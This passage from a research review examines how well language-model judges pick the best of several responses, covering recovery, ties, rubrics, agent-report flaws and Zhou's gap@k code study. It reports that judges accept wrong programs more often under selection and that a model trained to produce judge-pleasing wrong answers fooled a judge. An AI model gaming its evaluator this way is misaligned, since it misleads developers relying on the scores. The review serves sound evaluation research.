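The 21% figure depends on reference labels that probably didn't come from people. Landesberg used labels released with an earlier project, apparently *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which took its trusted labels from GPT-5 for a nearly identical set of Arena prompts. If so, the test measures how well a judge reproduces GPT-5's labels.

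That makes it odd that the judge is supposed to be the same version of GPT-5. In a later test on 40 prompts, GPT-5 scored responses one at a time and recovered 79.8%, almost four times as much as in the main test. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the main test may have reused scores from the earlier project's judge, which cost a sixteenth as much as that project's source of trusted labels. The main result is therefore better evidence about the measures than about GPT-5.

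Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Every judge had a lower correlation within prompts than overall. GPT-5.2 may lead partly because it is similar to the model that probably produced the labels.

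The same judge's results can also vary widely between tests. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 43.6% here and 26.2% on another 100 prompts. It recovered only 2.2%, despite an overall correlation of 0.70, in a pilot that matched ordinary best-of-n more closely, with all four responses sampled from one model and GPT-5.2 supplying the labels. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so the 2.2% could easily be far off.

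Correctness labels do not depend on anyone's opinion. On 512 maths problems with known answers, Landesberg found a within-prompt correlation of 0.30 and a recovery of 30%. The labels in the main test therefore do not fully explain its modest recovery.

### Scores or comparisons

If a judge ties two responses because its ratings are coarse, asking it to compare them directly may reveal a preference. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs, with a prompt that allowed the judge to answer A, B or tie. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the judge had scored two responses equally but their labels differed, it now chose one 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases.

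The 61.2% is for best-of-2, so it isn't comparable with the best-of-4 result. The pairs also included 500 in which one response was deliberately unhelpful. The judge was almost always right about these, which inflated the total.

Comparing every pair of four responses takes six requests with two responses each, while scoring the responses individually takes four requests. In a strict test of this method, recovery fell from 26.2% with scores to 12.3% with comparisons for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These tests had only 100 and 40 prompts, so chance may account for some of the loss. In a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, comparisons raised best-of-4 recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. The gain from comparing two responses may therefore not carry over to four.

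Averaging several ratings of the same response is another way to break ties. With five ratings each, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%. The judge's accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so many of the ties must have been broken in favor of the wrong response. Asking for more ratings only when the top two responses were close achieved most of that gain for less than half the cost.

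Rescaling a judge's scores does little to improve its selections. Landesberg fitted a curve that converted each judge's scores to the scale of the labels without changing their order. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, while recovery hardly changed. A developer tracking only the correlation would have seen an improvement that made almost no difference to the answers users received.

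### Selecting with a rubric

Zhang and colleagues, who also tested rubrics in training, found much more encouraging results for selection. Two small policies, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote up to 40 answers to each of 200 medical and 200 scientific questions. Two larger judges, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, used the question's rubric to give each answer an overall score from 0 to 100. The policies never saw the rubric. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the selected answer on each rubric item.

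Selection beat a single answer in all 32 combinations of policy, judge, subject and number of samples. The average gain was 7.8 points out of 100 for best-of-4 and 17.2 points for best-of-40. Single answers scored about 26 to 55 points, depending on the policy and subject.

Under the bell-curve model, the gain from best-of-40 should be about 2.1 times the gain from best-of-4, and the actual ratio was 2.2. So recovery seems to have stayed about the same from 4 to 40 samples, with no sign that the judges increasingly picked answers they overrated.

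The grader provided a check on the judges because it scored rubric items one by one, while they gave a single overall score. If a judge had overrated an answer by chance, the grader would usually have given it a lower score. The gains therefore show that the selected answers met more of the rubric, as scored by a larger model.

The judge was told to consider correctness too, but the grader marked only the items in the rubric, so these results don't show that the answers were medically or scientifically better in ways the rubric left out. If a rubric for a question about chest pain asked for possible causes and advice to seek urgent care, an answer could satisfy both items and also recommend a dangerous dose of aspirin. The grader could also share the judges' mistakes, particularly those of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the grader's family. Certifying the medical answers would require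 a panel of doctors.

The judges also had a ready-made rubric for each question, which many deployed systems lack. For a new user question, a developer would have to generate a rubric first or run the judge without one.

Judging unfinished answers was harder. Another experiment used beam search, in which the policy wrote several continuations at a time and the judge chose which to extend. On scientific questions, the larger policy scored 55.1 without a judge and between 40.5 and 54.8 with one. On medical questions, it scored 52.2 without a judge and up to 66.0 with one, though the smallest search with the weaker judge lowered its score to 46.4.

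### One sound report among several flawed ones

A research agent searches the web, reads sources and writes a report, so choosing the best of several attempts may mean reading several long records. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, built a benchmark for judges of such agents. They had a language model plant one small flaw in a copy of each real record or report. In one report, the model swapped two citations. In another, it changed "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound. Two trained annotators checked every pair to confirm that only the copy had the flaw.

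The judge scored the two versions separately and passed if the original scored higher. The best of the 14 judges passed for 45.7% of the flaws in reasoning, 54.5% in tool use and 47.5% in final reports. Because a tie counted as a failure, these results are further from guessing than they look. Qwen3-32B passed for none of the 140 reasoning flaws, presumably because it gave both versions the same score almost every time. As in Landesberg's test, the scores were too coarse to show any difference the judge might have noticed.

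Accuracy fell further when the original had to outscore four to seven flawed versions at once. The drop was largest for the agents' working records and smaller for final reports, which are shorter and easier to compare. Some drop was inevitable, since a judge that fails on any one pair also fails on the group. The benchmark also weights all failures equally, so preferring a report with a grammatical error counts the same as preferring one with an invented finding, although the grammatical error would do a user little harm.

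Showing the judge less text made it more accurate. When GPT-5.4 scored only the affected step of the agent's reasoning and the steps before it, its accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.7%. For final reports, scoring only the affected passage raised accuracy from 38.0% to 55.3%. In practice, a developer wouldn't know in advance where the flaw is and would have to run the judge on every step or passage, then combine the scores.

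The judges included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have replaced, so the exact accuracy figures are probably out of date. The benchmark's flawed copies are also more alike than separate attempts by an agent would be, which makes choosing between them harder.

### Programs that look right

Unit tests can check whether a program is correct without relying on anyone's opinion. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems. The same model then judged the programs by reading the problem and the code, without a reference solution or the ability to run anything.

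Zhou's measure, gap@k, looks at the program selected from k candidates:

gap@k = share of selected programs that the judge accepts − share that pass the unit tests

The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the test pass rate grew from 0.20 with one candidate to 0.588 with 16. The share of selected programs that passed the tests barely changed, from 27% to 29%, so the judge's acceptance rate must have risen from about 47% to 88%. A developer who relied on the judge would have thought the programs had improved greatly.

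Much of this increase is expected from how selection works. In an earlier check on the same problems, the judge accepted about 45% of wrong programs. If its verdicts were independent, it would almost certainly accept at least one of 16 wrong programs, and selection would return it. The pass rate hardly moved, and that result is more informative.

The judge was useful overall, since it accepted about 88% of correct programs. If it had been equally accurate on every problem, and correct programs had been spread evenly, more than 40% of its selections would have passed. Fewer did, probably because the correct programs were concentrated on a few easy problems, where almost any choice would pass, as with the easy and hard prompts in the first example. Unlike recovery, the gap leaves out the best result possible with the 16 candidates, so it can't show whether the judge overlooked correct programs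 or had few to find.

The gap also depends heavily on how readily the judge accepts programs. Zhou had other models judge the same programs under a strict instruction and a more lenient one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap at 16 candidates was −0.106 with the strict instruction and +0.722 with the lenient one. A negative gap means the judge accepted fewer of its selected programs than passed the tests. An acceptance rate therefore means very little if it is reported without the judge's instructions.

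Having the judge solve the problem first reduced the gap for a capable judge. An 8-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 0.378 when it only assessed the programs, and 0.227 when it had to commit to its own solution first. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge's gap rose from 0.588 to 0.637 because most of its own solutions were wrong.

Zhou explains this with a bound. Suppose a judge works out its own answer without being influenced by the candidate answer, and accepts the candidate only if the two match. It can then accept a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake, so it accepts wrong answers no more often than it gets such problems wrong. The bound doesn't apply to a judge that only assesses whether an answer looks right.

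The effect was much stronger for school mathematics, where each answer is a single number. The wrong answers came from a model that Zhou had trained to produce answers the judge would accept. The judge still accepted 71.9% of them when told to recompute the answer itself. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the candidate's answer throughout. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 made far fewer mistakes on maths after solving each problem separately.

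Solving the problem itself first helps a judge less when there are many good answers. A judge could write its own summary of the dating post, but a different summary might be just as good.

### Why the results differ

Zhang and colleagues found that selection steadily improved answers, while Zhou found almost no improvement. Both results can be right because the studies differed in the judge's task, the judge's strength and the measure of success.

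Judging an answer against a rubric mostly requires reading carefully to check whether it contains certain things, while judging code without tests requires working out what the program will do. How well a judge selects also depends on the candidates. On RewardBench 2, where each correct response competes with three incorrect ones, the judge in one of Landesberg's tests recovered 86.7% of the possible gain. It had much less basis for choosing among four similar responses from related models.

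In Zhou's main experiment, a very small model judged its own work, so it was likely to misunderstand a problem in the same way twice. Zhang and colleagues used judges several times larger than the policies. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) tested judges on responses that all came from the same model, and a judge with 8 billion parameters improved the output substantially less than one with 70 billion. Wang and colleagues' results show that size alone isn't enough, since they used leading commercial models, which had to judge long records with small flaws.

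The graders also differed in whether they gave partial credit. A rubric gives credit for each item an answer meets, while unit tests usually fail any program that isn't fully correct. A judge that chose programs with four bugs over programs with five would score better on a rubric that counted bugs avoided, but none of its programs would pass the tests.

### Testing a judge before relying on it

A developer who plans to use a judge for best-of-n can test it on a few hundred prompts. The candidates should come from the model that will write them in practice, at the same temperature. Landesberg showed that other candidates can easily make a judge look better than it is. Adding one deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt's candidates raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at choosing among the other four.

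The next step is to compute the within-prompt correlation and the share of ties. If the judge ties most pairs but ranks the rest well, finer scores, repeated ratings or direct comparisons may help. If it ranks the untied pairs badly, it needs a better prompt, a reference answer or a stronger model. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. This is only a rough guide, because the same analysis estimates that a correlation of 0.17 is enough to recover 25%, but the judge in the main test had 0.27 and recovered 21%.

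Recovery has to be measured with as many candidates as the system will use, because a judge that works well with 4 candidates may pick one it badly overrates when there are 64. Measuring recovery in full requires a trusted label for every candidate, which means 19,200 labels for 300 prompts with 64 candidates each. A smaller test labels only the judge's pick and one random candidate per prompt, which takes 600 labels. This gives the gain over random selection, but not what share of the possible gain the judge achieved. Precision is also limited. When Landesberg used labels for only about 500 of the 5,000 prompts, the estimated recovery was 23%, with a margin of about 6 points either way.

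The labels must come from something that doesn't share the judge's errors. Unit tests and known answers are best when available, and people are the obvious choice otherwise. A second model can catch some mistakes, as WebGPT's validation reward model did, but adding more models of the same kind may not help much. In Zhou's experiments, three judges from two model families all accepted the same wrong program 16% of the time, 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

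A judge that fails these tests may still be good enough to rank whole models, because its errors on individual prompts can average out. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that the usual measures of a judge's reliability, such as whether it changes its verdict when the answers swap places, mostly reflect pairs that are close in quality. Mistakes on those pairs do little harm to an overall ranking. But in best-of-n, the judge may have to choose among answers that are all close in quality.

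The test also needs to be repeated when the policy changes. Landesberg and Narayan adjusted a judge's scores to match trusted labels for one policy's responses, then checked the adjusted scores on other policies. The scores were still accurate on average for three of them, but were 0.31 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a deliberately unhelpful one. A small set of new labels for each policy was enough to detect the error.
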